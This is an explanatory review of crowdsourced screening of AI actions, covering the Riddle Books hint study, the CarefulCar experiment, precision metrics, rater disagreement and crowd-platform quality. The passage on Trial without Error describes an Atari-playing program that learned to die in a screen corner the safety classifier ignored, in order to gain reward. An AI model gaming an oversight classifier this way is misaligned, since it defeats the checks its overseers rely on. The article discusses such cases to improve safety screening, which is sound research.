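# Using crowd workers to screen an AI system's actions before deployment: precision, cost and worker quality

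## What it means to screen an AI system's actions

Many AI systems choose from a fixed set of items, such as films to recommend on a streaming service or ads to show. An item that suits one situation can do harm in another. For example, a violent film is a reasonable suggestion for an adult but a bad one for a small child, even if the child would happily watch it. Screening such a system's actions means deciding beforehand which items it may use in which situations. Specialists have usually done this by hand-coding the limits. An alternative is crowdsourcing, in which a company or research group divides a large job into short tasks and pays members of the public to do them, typically through an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

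Few experiments have tested this use of crowd workers. The main ones come from a computer science group at the University of Hawai‘i at Hilo. In *Using the Crowd to Prevent Harmful AI Behavior*, Mandel, Best and colleagues (2020) had Mechanical Turk workers screen the hints in a children's mathematics game.

### Hints in Riddle Books

The game, Riddle Books, comes from the Center for Game Science at the University of Washington, and more than 350,000 people have played it online. It teaches pupils in third to fifth grade to turn a word problem into a diagram. If John has 6 apples and 4 grapes and the pupil has to find how much fruit he has, the pupil should draw a block for the apples, a block for the grapes and a bracket around both for the total. A pupil who gets stuck can press a button for a hint.

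The original hints did not seem to help much, so the Center showed education experts diagrams where pupils had got stuck and asked them to write a hint for each. They wrote roughly 100 new hints. The Center planned to give these to a reinforcement learning system, a program that tries options, observes the results and shifts towards the options that work. The system would distinguish about 540 situations, each defined by the level of the game and the diagram on the pupil's screen. Any hint could in principle appear in any situation, which gives some 54,000 combinations, and each new hint would add about 540 more.

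Many of the hints are wrong. One hint, for example, does not apply to a pupil whose diagram already has a block for the story's six flying cats. On its own, the system would learn which hints are bad by showing them to children and recording the results. Mandel and colleagues reject this approach because it would give false or misleading information to pupils who are just learning the subject. Training the system on simulated pupils would avoid this harm only if the simulation were nearly perfect. They also decide against training a classifier on examples of good and bad hints, because its mistakes would still reach children.

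The Center had already tried the most cautious policy available. According to *Let's Keep It Safe* (Mandel, Best and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same study, the Center first showed each new hint only in the exact situation for which an expert had written it. Results were poor, "likely due to the system being overconstrained". The paper gives no figures and no test of that explanation, but it is plausible because the policy permitted only about 100 of 54,000 combinations, less than 0.2%, which leaves a learning system very few options.

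Somebody therefore has to go through the combinations. There are many experts in education, but very few know how pupils behave in this particular game, and one person would need 450 hours to check 54,000 combinations at half a minute each. Mandel and colleagues argue that writing a good hint takes real expertise, but deciding where an existing hint fits takes only basic English and mathematics. They therefore have experts write the hints and crowd workers judge where they fit.

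### The terms, on one table

The formal vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. A *state*, s, is the situation in which the system must act, here a level and a diagram. An *action*, a, is one thing the system could do there, here showing a particular hint. The unit to screen is the *state-action pair*. Mandel and colleagues assume a true function, C(s, a), unavailable to the system, that is true exactly when action a is not harmful in state s. They aim to use people's answers to build a second function, Ĉ(s, a), that matches C as closely as possible. This second function is the *constraint*, and the system may take only actions for which it is true. The constraint applies in the same way however the system chooses among the remaining actions.

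A worker's "yes" to a pair is a *permission*. If the action is in fact harmful in that state, it is a *wrong permission*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that workers judge 1,000 pairs:

| | Harmless in fact | Harmful in fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Blocked | 140 | 660 | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of pairs that are harmless before screening (300 of 1,000, or 30%). *Precision* is the share of permissions that are correct (160 of 200, or 80%). *Recall* is the share of all harmless pairs that receive a permission (160 of 300, or 53%). *Yield* is what a given amount of work produces. Here, 1,000 judgements produce 200 permissions, 160 of them correct.

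Precision means little without the base rate. A worker who answered "yes" to every pair in the table would have 30% precision and 100% recall without looking at the diagrams. In the plainest version of the Riddle Books task, the workers' precision was 27%, but Mandel and colleagues report no base rate for the game, so it is unclear whether the workers did better than they would have by approving everything.

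They put precision first because a child may see a harmful hint that workers permit, whereas blocking a harmless one only leaves the system with one option fewer. For this reason, the 2019 version describes the constraints as not yet ready for direct deployment, even though the best design had reached a precision of over 70% in two separate experiments. It proposes that experts confirm the crowd's permissions before the system uses them.

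A well-known weakness of precision as a target is that workers can score high by permitting very few pairs. If the workers in the table had permitted only the five most obvious pairs and got all five right, precision would be 100% and recall under 2%. The Center's first trial had this problem, since presumably almost every hint was correct in its own state, but the system was still of little use. Mandel and colleagues therefore also use the number of permitted pairs as a rough stand-in for recall. Measuring true recall would require finding all the harmless pairs that the workers turned down, which is a much bigger job than checking the ones they approved.

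### The other meaning of precision

Social networks also report precision, but because their moderators look for bad items, they use it to mean the share of flagged items that were really bad. Meta's *Precision* (2025) officially defines it as the share of the content the company acted against that broke its rules. By that definition, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. These figures cover only what Meta removed, not the harmful posts it left up.

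It is easy to reverse the meaning of a precision figure. In an example on its definition page, Meta explains a precision of 98% to 99% as meaning that 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items were "incorrectly identified as violating", which clearly should read "correctly".

In the table above, a moderator would count the 800 blocked pairs as flags. Of these, 660 were harmful, which makes a precision of 82.5% in the moderator's sense. The 40 harmful pairs that got through are the moderator's missed harm, and they are also the 40 wrong permissions. Now let the workers become less careful and miss 40 more, with everything else unchanged:

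| | 40 harmful pairs missed | 80 harmful pairs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of permissions | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 240 (67%) |
| Precision of flags | 660 of 800 (82.5%) | 620 of 760 (81.6%) |
| Recall of flags | 660 of 700 (94%) | 620 of 700 (89%) |

The precision of the flags barely changes, but the precision of the permissions drops by 13 points. The number of permissions rises from 200 to 240, and all 40 additional ones are incorrect. A count of "yes" answers is therefore a fair proxy for recall only among designs of similar precision.

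An audit of the social network Bluesky gives an idea of how far apart the two measures can lie in practice. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, judged 1,000 posts that the network's default moderation service had labelled and 1,000 random ones. They agreed with 83.7% of the labels. In the random sample, however, they found 4.5 times as many harmful posts as the service had, a recall of 22.2%. Apply those two rates to the table of 1,000 pairs and about 155 of the 700 harmful pairs are caught, at the price of 30 harmless ones. Some 815 pairs pass, only 270 of them harmless. That is a precision of 33% for permissions, against a base rate of 30%. (On a network where nearly all posts are harmless to begin with, most of what passes will be harmless too, however weak the moderation.)

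Language models that screen content raise the same problem. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares general-purpose models with "guard" models, which are built to sort content into safe and unsafe. All four guards it covers raise fewer false alarms than the general models do on average, but it reports that two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, miss 34.5% and 50.2% of the harmful items. Even if these two let through every harmless item in the paper's table, their precision of permissions could not exceed about 55% and 46%.

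Papers also differ in which error they call a false positive and which a false negative. *ExpGuard* (2026), on moderation in finance, medicine and law, calls harmful content marked as safe a false negative and ranks it as the most critical error where safety is at stake. Mandel and colleagues call the equivalent error a false positive, because their "positive" answer is that the action is harmless.

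Moderators have a measure close to the one needed for screening. Facebook (2021) described prevalence, which covers the violating content that people see because the company missed it, as its most important metric. Meta estimates prevalence from views, so a prevalence of at most 0.04% means no more than 4 violating views in every 10,000. Apart from the weighting by views, prevalence is the share of items let through that should have been blocked, or 100% minus precision in the screening sense.

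### One state where the action is known to be harmless

In the Riddle Books method, Mandel and colleagues assume that for every action a′, one can produce at least one state s′ in which C(s′, a′) is true. They consider this a weak assumption because designers usually make an action with some situation in mind. For example, each line of a telemarketing script has an ideal moment, and every hint in Riddle Books came with the diagram that had prompted an expert to write it. They add that if nobody can name a state in which an action is safe, it is unclear why the system has that action.

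The assumption supplies about 100 pairs with a known answer without taking more expert time. These pairs can be used to test workers and to show them what a hint is for. But because the known answer is always "yes", the pairs expose workers who refuse too much and miss those who approve too much, who produce the wrong permissions. The assumption can also fail. A fraudulent ad has no harmless state, however clearly the advertiser pictured the intended customer, so a screen based on the advertiser's account would start from a wrong permission.

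### Baby products after a stillbirth

Advertising is the other application that Mandel and colleagues discuss, starting with a real case. In 2018 Gillian Brockell, a video editor at The Washington Post whose baby had been stillborn, published an open letter to Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and the credit data company Experian. As CBS News reported in *Woman writes heartbreaking note to tech companies*, she was still getting ads for maternity clothes when she came home from the hospital. By her account, clicking "I don't want to see this ad" made matters worse, because the software then treated her as having given birth and sent her ads for nursing bras and strollers. Rob Goldman, then Facebook's vice-president for ads, apologised and said that a setting to block ads on painful topics existed but needed improvement.

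The system used her clicks as feedback but learned the wrong thing from them, and she had to see another ad each time it learned. The objection to trial and error therefore applies outside children's mathematics too.

When ads are screened, the state is a user together with her recent posts, and the action is one ad. Mandel and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who sees real examples of users and their posts would notice a conflict that no designer had thought to list. Their sample rule permits an ad if the user is female and her recent posts have drawn few sad reactions. They describe their designs as easy to apply to other fields, but for advertising they only drew the two interfaces, which they label mock-ups in the 2019 version, and no worker judged an ad. Advertising is also a much larger problem than Riddle Books, which has 540 states. A social network has at least one state per user,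 and these states change with every post.

### Where the idea comes from

The immediate forerunner is *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), in which learning programs played three Atari video games while a human overseer watched every frame at reduced speed and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one. In Road Runner, for instance, losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe. After about four and a half hours, a classifier trained on the overseer's decisions took over. No catastrophes occurred in Pong or Space Invaders, and the death rate in Road Runner fell to 0.0001 per frame, from 0.005 without oversight.

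In an earlier attempt at Road Runner, the program found a way around the classifier. Dying at the right moment let it replay the first level and collect more points. The classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen and die there, where the classifier did not react. Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 training frames they had labelled and found errors. Twenty minutes of corrections, followed by retraining, cut the death rate by a factor of 20. Precision counts each permitted pair only once, but a system that learns may repeat one wrongly permitted action many times if it earns a reward.

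Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time their method would need. They multiplied the time per observation by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to learn from. For Pong, that came to 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, a little over four hours. But a program that has already learned to avoid catastrophes attempts one only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. They concluded that their implementation would not scale to more complex environments. They left reducing human labour as an open problem, but suggested, among other things, calling on the human only in unfamiliar or dangerous situations and recording why an action is catastrophic.

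Robotics researchers are still working on how to supervise learning robots. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes systems that let a person take over from the robot, and notes that the operator generally has to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. The paper proposes giving those jobs to a second learning program and keeping the human as a backup.

Two of the paper's authors were the only overseers in the Atari experiments, so the results don't show how well outsiders would do. Mandel and colleagues studied both this question and the one about labour, and they moved the judging out of live operation. A worker on Mechanical Turk can spend half a minute on a pair while other workers judge other pairs, without pausing a game.

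## Deciding what counts as harm and who should judge it

Before workers can judge an action, whoever sets the task has to decide how far ahead to look for harm and whose opinion counts when workers disagree. Riddle Books largely avoids both problems, because a false hint misleads the pupil as soon as she reads it and anyone who knows the mathematics will agree it is false. The problems are harder to avoid in the many other systems that act in long sequences or on matters where reasonable people differ.

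Mandel and colleagues count only harm that comes from a particular action, such as an offensive remark by a chatbot. They exclude harm that comes from having the system at all, such as self-driving trucks putting drivers out of work. Screening cannot prevent such harm, since no single action causes it.

### How far ahead to look

A constraint covers one action in one state, but most systems take many actions in a row. Mandel and colleagues therefore distinguish three readings of "harmful":

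- Immediate: the damage comes directly after the action.
- Next action: the damage comes before the system reaches another state in which it has a choice.
- Long term: the damage will come whatever the system does afterwards.

Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard on a motorway and avoids an obstacle, but seconds later the vehicles behind run into the car, and nothing it does after braking can prevent this. The long-term reading forbids the braking, but the first two readings permit it because the car has another choice before the crash, even though every option is bad.

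If the system has a model of how traffic behaves, it makes no practical difference whether people judge immediate or long-term harm, because the system can predict that braking leads to a crash. Most real systems lack such a model. Given only immediate constraints, such a system treats braking as permitted, brakes, and ends up in a state where every action is harmful. It needs people to judge long-term harm. If they don't do this of their own accord, the task has to ask them about whole sequences of actions, which is much more work.

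The long-term reading is also more lenient than it sounds, because it permits any action that leaves at least one safe way forward. This works only if workers block the bad options and permit the good one in the states that follow. A wrong refusal in a chain of actions can leave the system with no permitted action, whereas in Riddle Books the system loses one hint.

### The CarefulCar experiment

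Mandel and colleagues built a small video game called CarefulCar to find out which reading people use when nobody specifies one. The player steers a self-driving car through a network of roads to a goal. Roadblocks destroy the car, one-way roads force it in one direction, and ice patches send it in a random direction. The car keeps moving if the player does nothing, so waiting is not safe.

The 299 participants, all Mechanical Turk workers, first played three levels to learn the rules. They then looked at eight situations, each with a proposed direction, and said whether it was safe for the car to go that way.

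The researchers also varied who would bear the harm, since people might think harder about harm to themselves. They randomly assigned workers to three groups. In the first, 104 workers expected a 20-cent bonus, lost 5 cents for each unsafe move they called safe and gained 1 cent for each safe move they called safe. The 87 workers in the second group read that these rules would apply to the next worker's bonus, while their own stayed at 20 cents. This was untrue, and the researchers explained it afterwards. For the remaining 108 workers, only a fictitious car was at stake.

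The table gives the share of each group that called the move safe. The "Safe?" column follows the long-term reading.

| | Where the move leads | Safe? | Own bonus | Next worker's bonus | Car only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Straight into a roadblock | No | 4% | 2% | 5% |
| Q2 | Away from the goal, no roadblocks | Yes | 94% | 91% | 94% |
| Q3 | Down a long one-way road into a roadblock | No | 1% | 1% | 2% |
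| Q4 | To a square where every exit hits a roadblock | No | 3% | 6% | 5% |
| Q5 | To a square with two blocked exits and one that leads to safety | Yes | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Q6 | To a square with two blocked exits and one that leads to a dead end like Q4's | No | 40% | 51% | 42% |
| Q7 | Onto an ice patch, 25% chance of a crash | Unclear | 25% | 39% | 31% |
| Q8 | Onto a row of ice patches, 1.2% chance of a crash | Unclear | 38% | 46% | 45% |

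In the three groups, 44%, 40% and 45% of workers matched the long-term reading exactly. No more than 5% matched the next-action reading, and nobody matched the immediate one. The long-term figures seem to cover only Q1 to Q6, because that reading has no definite answer for the ice questions. Multiplying the shares of right answers on those six questions gives similar figures of 47%, 38% and 45%, which supports this interpretation.

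Mandel and colleagues conclude that crowd workers are able and inclined to make sound long-term judgements, so the task need not prompt them to look ahead. For the rest of their study, they ask workers only about single state-action pairs. They contrast their result with a guess by Saunders and colleagues, who ran the Atari experiments, that people would struggle with delayed harm.

The experiment rules out the immediate reading, since almost nobody sent the car down the long one-way road in Q3. But more than half of the workers did not fully match the long-term reading, mostly because of Q6. The moves in Q4 and Q6 are both doomed, but to see this a worker has to look past one further choice in Q4 and two in Q6. The extra choice raised the share of wrong permissions from 3–6% to 40–51%.

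A worker who gets Q4 right and Q6 wrong fits none of the three readings, because such a person looks ahead, but only to a limited extent. Mandel and colleagues suggest that the mental effort of Q6 or the unfamiliar game may explain the result. Both explanations would also apply to many real tasks. Mandel and colleagues also warn that very long chains of actions could be even harder.

Such mistakes lower precision considerably. If a system met equally many situations like Q5 and Q6, the workers' permissions would have a precision of 65% to 69%, compared with a base rate of 50%. Even a majority vote among three workers would approve the doomed move 38% of the time if each worker had a 42% chance of getting it wrong.

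The claim that prompting is unnecessary is also untested, because no group received a prompt. The practice levels may even have acted as one, since a player who has crashed at the end of a one-way road learns to check where roads lead. CarefulCar players can also see the whole future on the screen, whereas workers judging a hint cannot see what the child will draw next, and those judging an ad cannot see how the user will feel about the twentieth one like it. Adding a line to the instructions that asks workers to think two or three steps ahead would cost almost nothing, and researchers could easily test it against the plain question.

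Most workers said "no" to both ice questions, Q7 and Q8, and Mandel and colleagues call this wise. That is fair for Q7, because if the bonus depended on whether the car crashed, a 25% chance of losing 5 cents would outweigh a 75% chance of gaining one. For Q8 the same calculation favours "yes" by almost a cent, yet 62% of the workers with their own bonus at stake said "no". A crash was about twenty times less likely in Q8 than in Q7, but the share of "yes" answers rose by only 7 to 14 points. Perhaps workers could not work out the odds or took "safe" to mean free of any risk. Either way, if some risk is acceptable, the question has to state how much.

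It made little difference who bore the harm. The three groups did not differ significantly on Q6. On Q7, workers with their own bonus at stake were more cautious than those playing for the next worker (p = 0.04), but not significantly more than those with only the car to protect. These results suggest that an uninvolved worker can follow a road to its end about as well as an involved one, but with only a few cents at stake, they cannot show how people judge serious harm to strangers.

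### Hard questions and contested ones

Nobody's opinion changes whether a move in CarefulCar is doomed or whether a hint is false. These questions can be hard, but each has a correct answer, so when two workers disagree, at least one is wrong.

Whether an ad is offensive is a different kind of question, because two people can understand the ad and the user's situation and still disagree. Some subjects fall in between. Mandel and colleagues mention nutrition, where expert opinion has changed so much over the decades that a tutoring system may have to accept a small risk of teaching something false.

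Their example of the contested extreme is the Moral Machine, a project by Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) on public preferences about self-driving cars. It presents fictional dilemmas, such as whether passengers or pedestrians should die. The choices are easy to understand but highly controversial. The questions in Riddle Books, by contrast, take effort but are fairly clear-cut.

Mandel and colleagues summarise the heavy criticism of the Moral Machine. Rodney Brooks, Ian Bogost and others objected that its dilemmas have little to do with what a self-driving car is likely to meet on the road. Awad and colleagues replied that they had simplified the dilemmas on purpose, to bring out general ethical rules. Others answered that how one simplifies is itself a source of bias. For example, the dilemmas leave out uncertainty, which is an important part of how people decide. Mandel and colleagues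 also raise a political concern that a company could claim to have consulted society while a small group of its own people kept control of the questions.

Their remedy is to show people real situations chosen at random instead of scenes a designer has invented. This removes one way of steering the answers, although the designer still chooses the wording and the list of actions. When harm is contested, random sampling can also miss rare but important cases. Few users of a social network have just had a stillbirth, so a random sample would rarely include such a user, and reviewers might never see the case that mattered most.

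Mandel and colleagues do not claim that Mechanical Turk is the right place for such questions. They consider its workers convenient for clear-cut decisions. For controversial ones, they think it is vital to include people with a real stake, such as teachers, parents and community leaders. They leave open how to handle questions that are both complex and controversial, such as when to reopen the economy during a pandemic, which requires weighing economic damage against the risk to lives.

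### How much raters differ

Annotation tasks typically collect three to five ratings per item, which is too few to tell a minority view from a mistake. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 chatbot conversations, in which users had tried to provoke the bot into an unsafe reply. After removing 19 raters for poor work, they had 104 ratings per conversation. Each rater answered 16 questions about possible harms, and a single "yes" made the rating "unsafe". Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

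Google's safety experts had labelled the same conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. In 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse. If the experts were always right, the crowd's permissions (its "safe" labels) had a precision of at most 69%, because the crowd labelled at most 96 of every 100 conversations "safe" and was wrong about at least 30 of them. But these experts also write the guidelines for raters, so some of the gap may only mean that the crowd did not know or share the company's policy.

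Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, examined whether such disagreements are related to raters' gender, age and ethnicity. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups, one for every combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 images, together with the prompts that produced them, on a five-point scale of harm.

Overall agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The differences between groups were statistically significant but small. A Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women against men and 0.503 for the youngest generation against the oldest. Most of the disagreement must therefore lie within these groups. In the oldest generation, East Asian raters and Latinx raters each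 agreed less within their own group than with outsiders. Young Black raters were the most cohesive group, with about 1.4 times as much agreement among themselves as with everyone else.

Small average differences between groups of raters can still change the result for individual images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated a typical safety check by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everybody else. The Black, Latinx and South Asian groups each flagged 24 to 28 images as biased that the other raters would probably have passed, or 5% to 6% of the 450 images in the category. The share is probably lower in ordinary material, because the researchers chose images that had divided earlier raters.

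The wording of the question matters about as much as who answers it. In *Whose View of Safety?* raters said how harmful they found an image themselves and how harmful others would find it. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, which appears to use the same ratings, give the averages on a scale from 0 to 4:

| | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters | 1.09 | 1.23 |
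| White raters | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

The gap between Black and White raters falls from 0.39 to 0.19 when they are asked about harm to others instead of harm to themselves. White raters' estimate for others (1.04) is close to what Black raters report for themselves (1.09), and men's estimate for others is higher than what women report for themselves. These are only averages, and the two groups may have had different images in mind. Still, anyone who has to use a general crowd would do well to ask about harm to others, since that is what a screen is supposed to prevent.

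The difference between women's and men's ratings hardly changed when Wang and colleagues removed the 350 sexual and gender-related images. They were testing a version of the idea that women give higher scores because many of the images sexualise women. The raters' comments also show that they judged things they weren't asked about. Some took a distorted face for a sign of pain, and others rated the prompt although the instructions stressed the image.

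Some disagreements that look like differences in values have other causes. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) says that people can disagree because they misunderstand the task, because the policy is ambiguous, or because they hold different values. Misunderstandings need better instructions and quality control, ambiguity needs a clearer policy, and differences in values need a discussion about whose view should count.

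To find out why raters judged the DICES conversations differently, researchers tagged each conversation with features such as "the model changes the subject", then searched for a short list of rules that would reproduce each rater's labels. They compared these rules with a list fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters had marked a conversation as unsafe whenever the user was offensive, even if the bot replied well. These raters had misread the task, which was to judge the bot. Others objected when the bot dodged a harmful remark instead of rejecting it, a point on which the policy was unclear. Labels also differed between groups. For example, after a user argued that the Earth is flat, the bot talked kindly about nature and asked whether he had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

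This evidence has two weak points. Oesterling and colleagues use 43,050 ratings, or 123 raters times 350 conversations, so they seem to have kept the 19 people whom Aroyo and colleagues removed for poor work. Some of the "policies" they recovered may therefore come from people who were clicking at random. The method also predicted only 71% to 83% of labels correctly in tests on language models, whose labels are probably more regular than people's. Oesterling and colleagues also concede that ambiguity and values are hard to separate, because making a vague rule precise usually means taking a side.

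### Four ways to handle contested cases

The most common way to define harm is with a written policy. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had more than 70 crowd workers check a language model's answers against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The workers agreed on whether an answer was safe in 81.68% of cases, compared with about half if they had assigned the same proportions of "safe" and "unsafe" labels at random. Agreement was lower, at 60.91%, on which of two answers was less harmful, a question the categories only partly settle.

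Besides improving agreement, a policy is quick for strangers to learn, lets outsiders criticise a particular sentence, and makes wrong answers identifiable. But it also lets whoever writes it decide which values apply, and Mandel and colleagues want to avoid that concentration of power. A policy also leaves gaps. Oesterling and colleagues note that a ban on "offensive language" does not settle whether a teacher may quote it. People who follow a policy closely can also miss harms it doesn't cover. In Rastogi and colleagues' comparison, raters trained in a safety policy missed many of the biased images that the mixed crowd flagged. The researchers had no data on the trained raters' backgrounds, so they could not tell whether the policy or the raters themselves were responsible.

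Past decisions can take the place of rules, as they do in case law. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) describes a three-step procedure for this. A program finds earlier cases whose text resembles the new one, a person marks each as a precedent or as not applicable, and the outcomes of the precedents determine the decision. For comparison, other decisions came from people who ticked the rules they had applied on a written list. The participants were 35 members of three Reddit communities, who decided which comments to keep, and 60 people from two demographic groups, who rated how toxic posts were.

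In four of the five groups, precedents made decisions significantly more accurate, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points. The advantage was significant only when the precedents were binding, not when people read them and then decided for themselves. The benefit seems to come more from having to follow precedents than from reading them.

That is also the main argument against precedents. A binding system repeats old mistakes and keeps applying old norms after a community has changed its mind. The accuracy figures count both kinds of error equally, so they do not show whether precedents reduce wrong permissions. A new system also has no past decisions to draw on. Riddle Books could start from the experts' original pairings of hint and diagram, but these are all permissions, and workers would also need examples of refusals.

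A third option is to choose raters from among the people the action may hurt, because they notice things that others miss. Parents who have lost a baby would know without a rule that an ad for strollers can be cruel, and members of an online community know customs that aren't in its guidelines. Involving them also answers the complaint that companies consult the public only for show.

The right people are hard to find. Demographic categories are a poor guide because raters within one group disagree so much. Those ads hurt Gillian Brockell because of what had happened to her, and most women on a panel of her age would not have had that experience. Asking bereaved parents to look through ads for baby products would itself do some harm. Rastogi and colleagues kept each image hidden until the rater chose to see it, which helps a little. The people affected also can't always judge. A false hint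 in Riddle Books would mislead the pupils who play it, and they would not notice. Teachers and parents can judge on their behalf, but they also get tired and distracted, and Mandel and colleagues expect that they would need attention checks too.

A general crowd is the sensible choice for clear-cut questions, because having a stake in the outcome does not make anyone better at spotting a false hint. The people affected have a claim to be heard on contested questions, however accurate crowd workers are.

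The fourth option is to keep all the answers instead of reducing them to one label. In an invented example, 100 people rate an ad and 20 call it harmful, so it passes by majority vote. If 15 of those 20 belong to a group of 20 bereaved parents, the full answers show that 75% of the parents object, against 6% of everyone else. Oesterling and colleagues suggest a similar approach for policies, adding rules specific to under-represented groups to those of the majority. In effect, each of these groups could veto an action. Vetoes by Black, Latinx and South Asian raters would have blocked up to 84 more (19%) of the 450 images that Rastogi and colleagues used to study bias.

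A split among workers can also come from error rather than a difference of opinion. On Q6 in CarefulCar, the workers split almost evenly, and everyone who called the move safe was wrong. Somebody therefore has to find out why workers disagree before deciding how much weight to give their answers.

Finding out how many people object to an ad also takes many raters. If one person in five finds an ad harmful, a panel of five will include nobody who objects about a third of the time. But collecting 104 ratings for each of the 54,000 combinations in Riddle Books would take 5.6 million judgements. So many ratings per combination make sense only for the few that a first, cheaper round has shown to be contested. Even then, the system must either show the ad or not, so somebody has to decide what share of raters must object to block it. A maker of baby clothes and a charity for bereaved parents would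 probably choose different thresholds.

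## Recruiting workers and confirming that people did the work

Mandel and colleagues recruited all their workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Anyone who wants to repeat the Riddle Books experiments will have to recruit workers elsewhere. Amazon also withdrew Mechanical Turk workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two services companies used to order labelling and human review. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, an organiser for the workers' advocacy group Turkopticon told CNBC that the platform had been in decline for years and that many workers had moved to its competitors.

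### Choosing a platform

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform built for researchers (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They suspected 41 of 49 Mechanical Turk participants (83.7%) of using a language model for at least one written answer, compared with 4 of 50 on Prolific (8%). They also found that 40.8% of Mechanical Turk participants, but none on Prolific, had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that somebody was running several accounts.

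Xu and Malkin could not be certain who had used a model. They flagged people who both copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something into every written answer, or who admitted to using AI. These signs can be wrong, but they are unlikely to be wrong often enough to explain a tenfold difference. The figures don't discredit the Riddle Books workers, who made their judgments before ChatGPT existed.

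Prolific requires participants to prove their identity. It says that it repeats the check without warning, giving people one hour to record a live video selfie, which it compares with their original identity document. It suspends anyone who fails. This makes it harder to run many accounts, but it cannot show who or what writes the answers between checks.

In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Andrew Gordon and colleagues looked for AI agents, programs that can fill in a survey without human help, among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less on every other platform. Even the flagged responses looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. Differences in quality among human respondents mattered several times more than AI agents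 did. Companies with their own participant panels did best, and marketplaces that pass on other companies' respondents did worst.

Prolific has a financial interest in these results. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study, built the detector and employs two of the researchers, including Gordon. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, objected that outsiders cannot check the claims because Prolific has not given them access to the detector.

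*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) is less reassuring. It found that 6% to 41% of participants failed tests for AI, depending on which of seven platforms they used, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If the tests catch every agent and people online fail them as rarely as people tested in person, the true shares of agents are about 4% to 40%. But people at home are probably less attentive, so humans may account for more of the failures than this estimate assumes. The two studies used different tests, so it is hard to say which is closer to the truth. A requester, the person or company that commissions the work, can at least run a small pilot on two platforms before paying for the whole job.

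### Entry requirements

For Riddle Books, Mandel and colleagues at first admitted only workers with an approval rating of at least 98%, the share of their past work that requesters had accepted. Later they also required 1,000 completed HITs (short paid batches of tasks on Mechanical Turk) and restricted the work to three countries, but answer quality did not visibly improve.

This is less surprising given how workers earned approval. Amazon approved work automatically if the requester did nothing for 30 days. Requesters also knowingly let bad work pass. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of the 44 who had noticed workers using language models, only 38.6% rejected the submissions and 29.5% took no action. Every participant in Xu and Malkin's survey had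 an approval rating above 98%, including the 41 suspects on Mechanical Turk.

Mandel and colleagues suspected that some of their workers were bots but did not prove it. The answers alone would not show whether they were right, since a script and a bored person who both click at random produce the same results. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* discusses a study by Webb and Tangney that mistakenly treated failed attention checks on Mechanical Turk as proof of bots. An identity check may stop a script, but it would not stop bored people from clicking at random.

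Asking workers about their skills is no more reliable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) had people decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant a group, one particular person or an unspecified individual. The 41 Prolific workers who had declared skills in English language got 68.5% right, compared with 69.0% for the 25 who had not. Hartmann suspects that many did not realise the category was supposed to mean linguistics. Seven local students with good results in linguistics classes got 80.8% right, but with so few students the difference from the crowd was not statistically significant (p = 0.104).

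Hartmann chose the students for their performance at similar work, which is more useful to a requester than a rating or a ticked box. A requester can do the equivalent with crowd workers by giving them a short test on the task itself.

### How much work to give one person

A worker who approves everything does more damage the more pairs they judge, which is the main reason to limit the work per person. If each of the 54,000 combinations of hint and situation in Riddle Books gets one judgement, a limit of 50 per worker means the job needs 1,080 people, and one careless worker spoils less than 0.1% of the judgements. Without a limit, the same person might judge thousands of pairs.

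Limiting how many pairs each worker can judge costs money because every new worker has to learn the task. If the instructions take five minutes and each judgement takes half a minute, a worker who judges ten pairs spends half the paid time on instructions, compared with 9% for a worker who judges 100. Ten answers are also too few to tell a good worker from a bad one.

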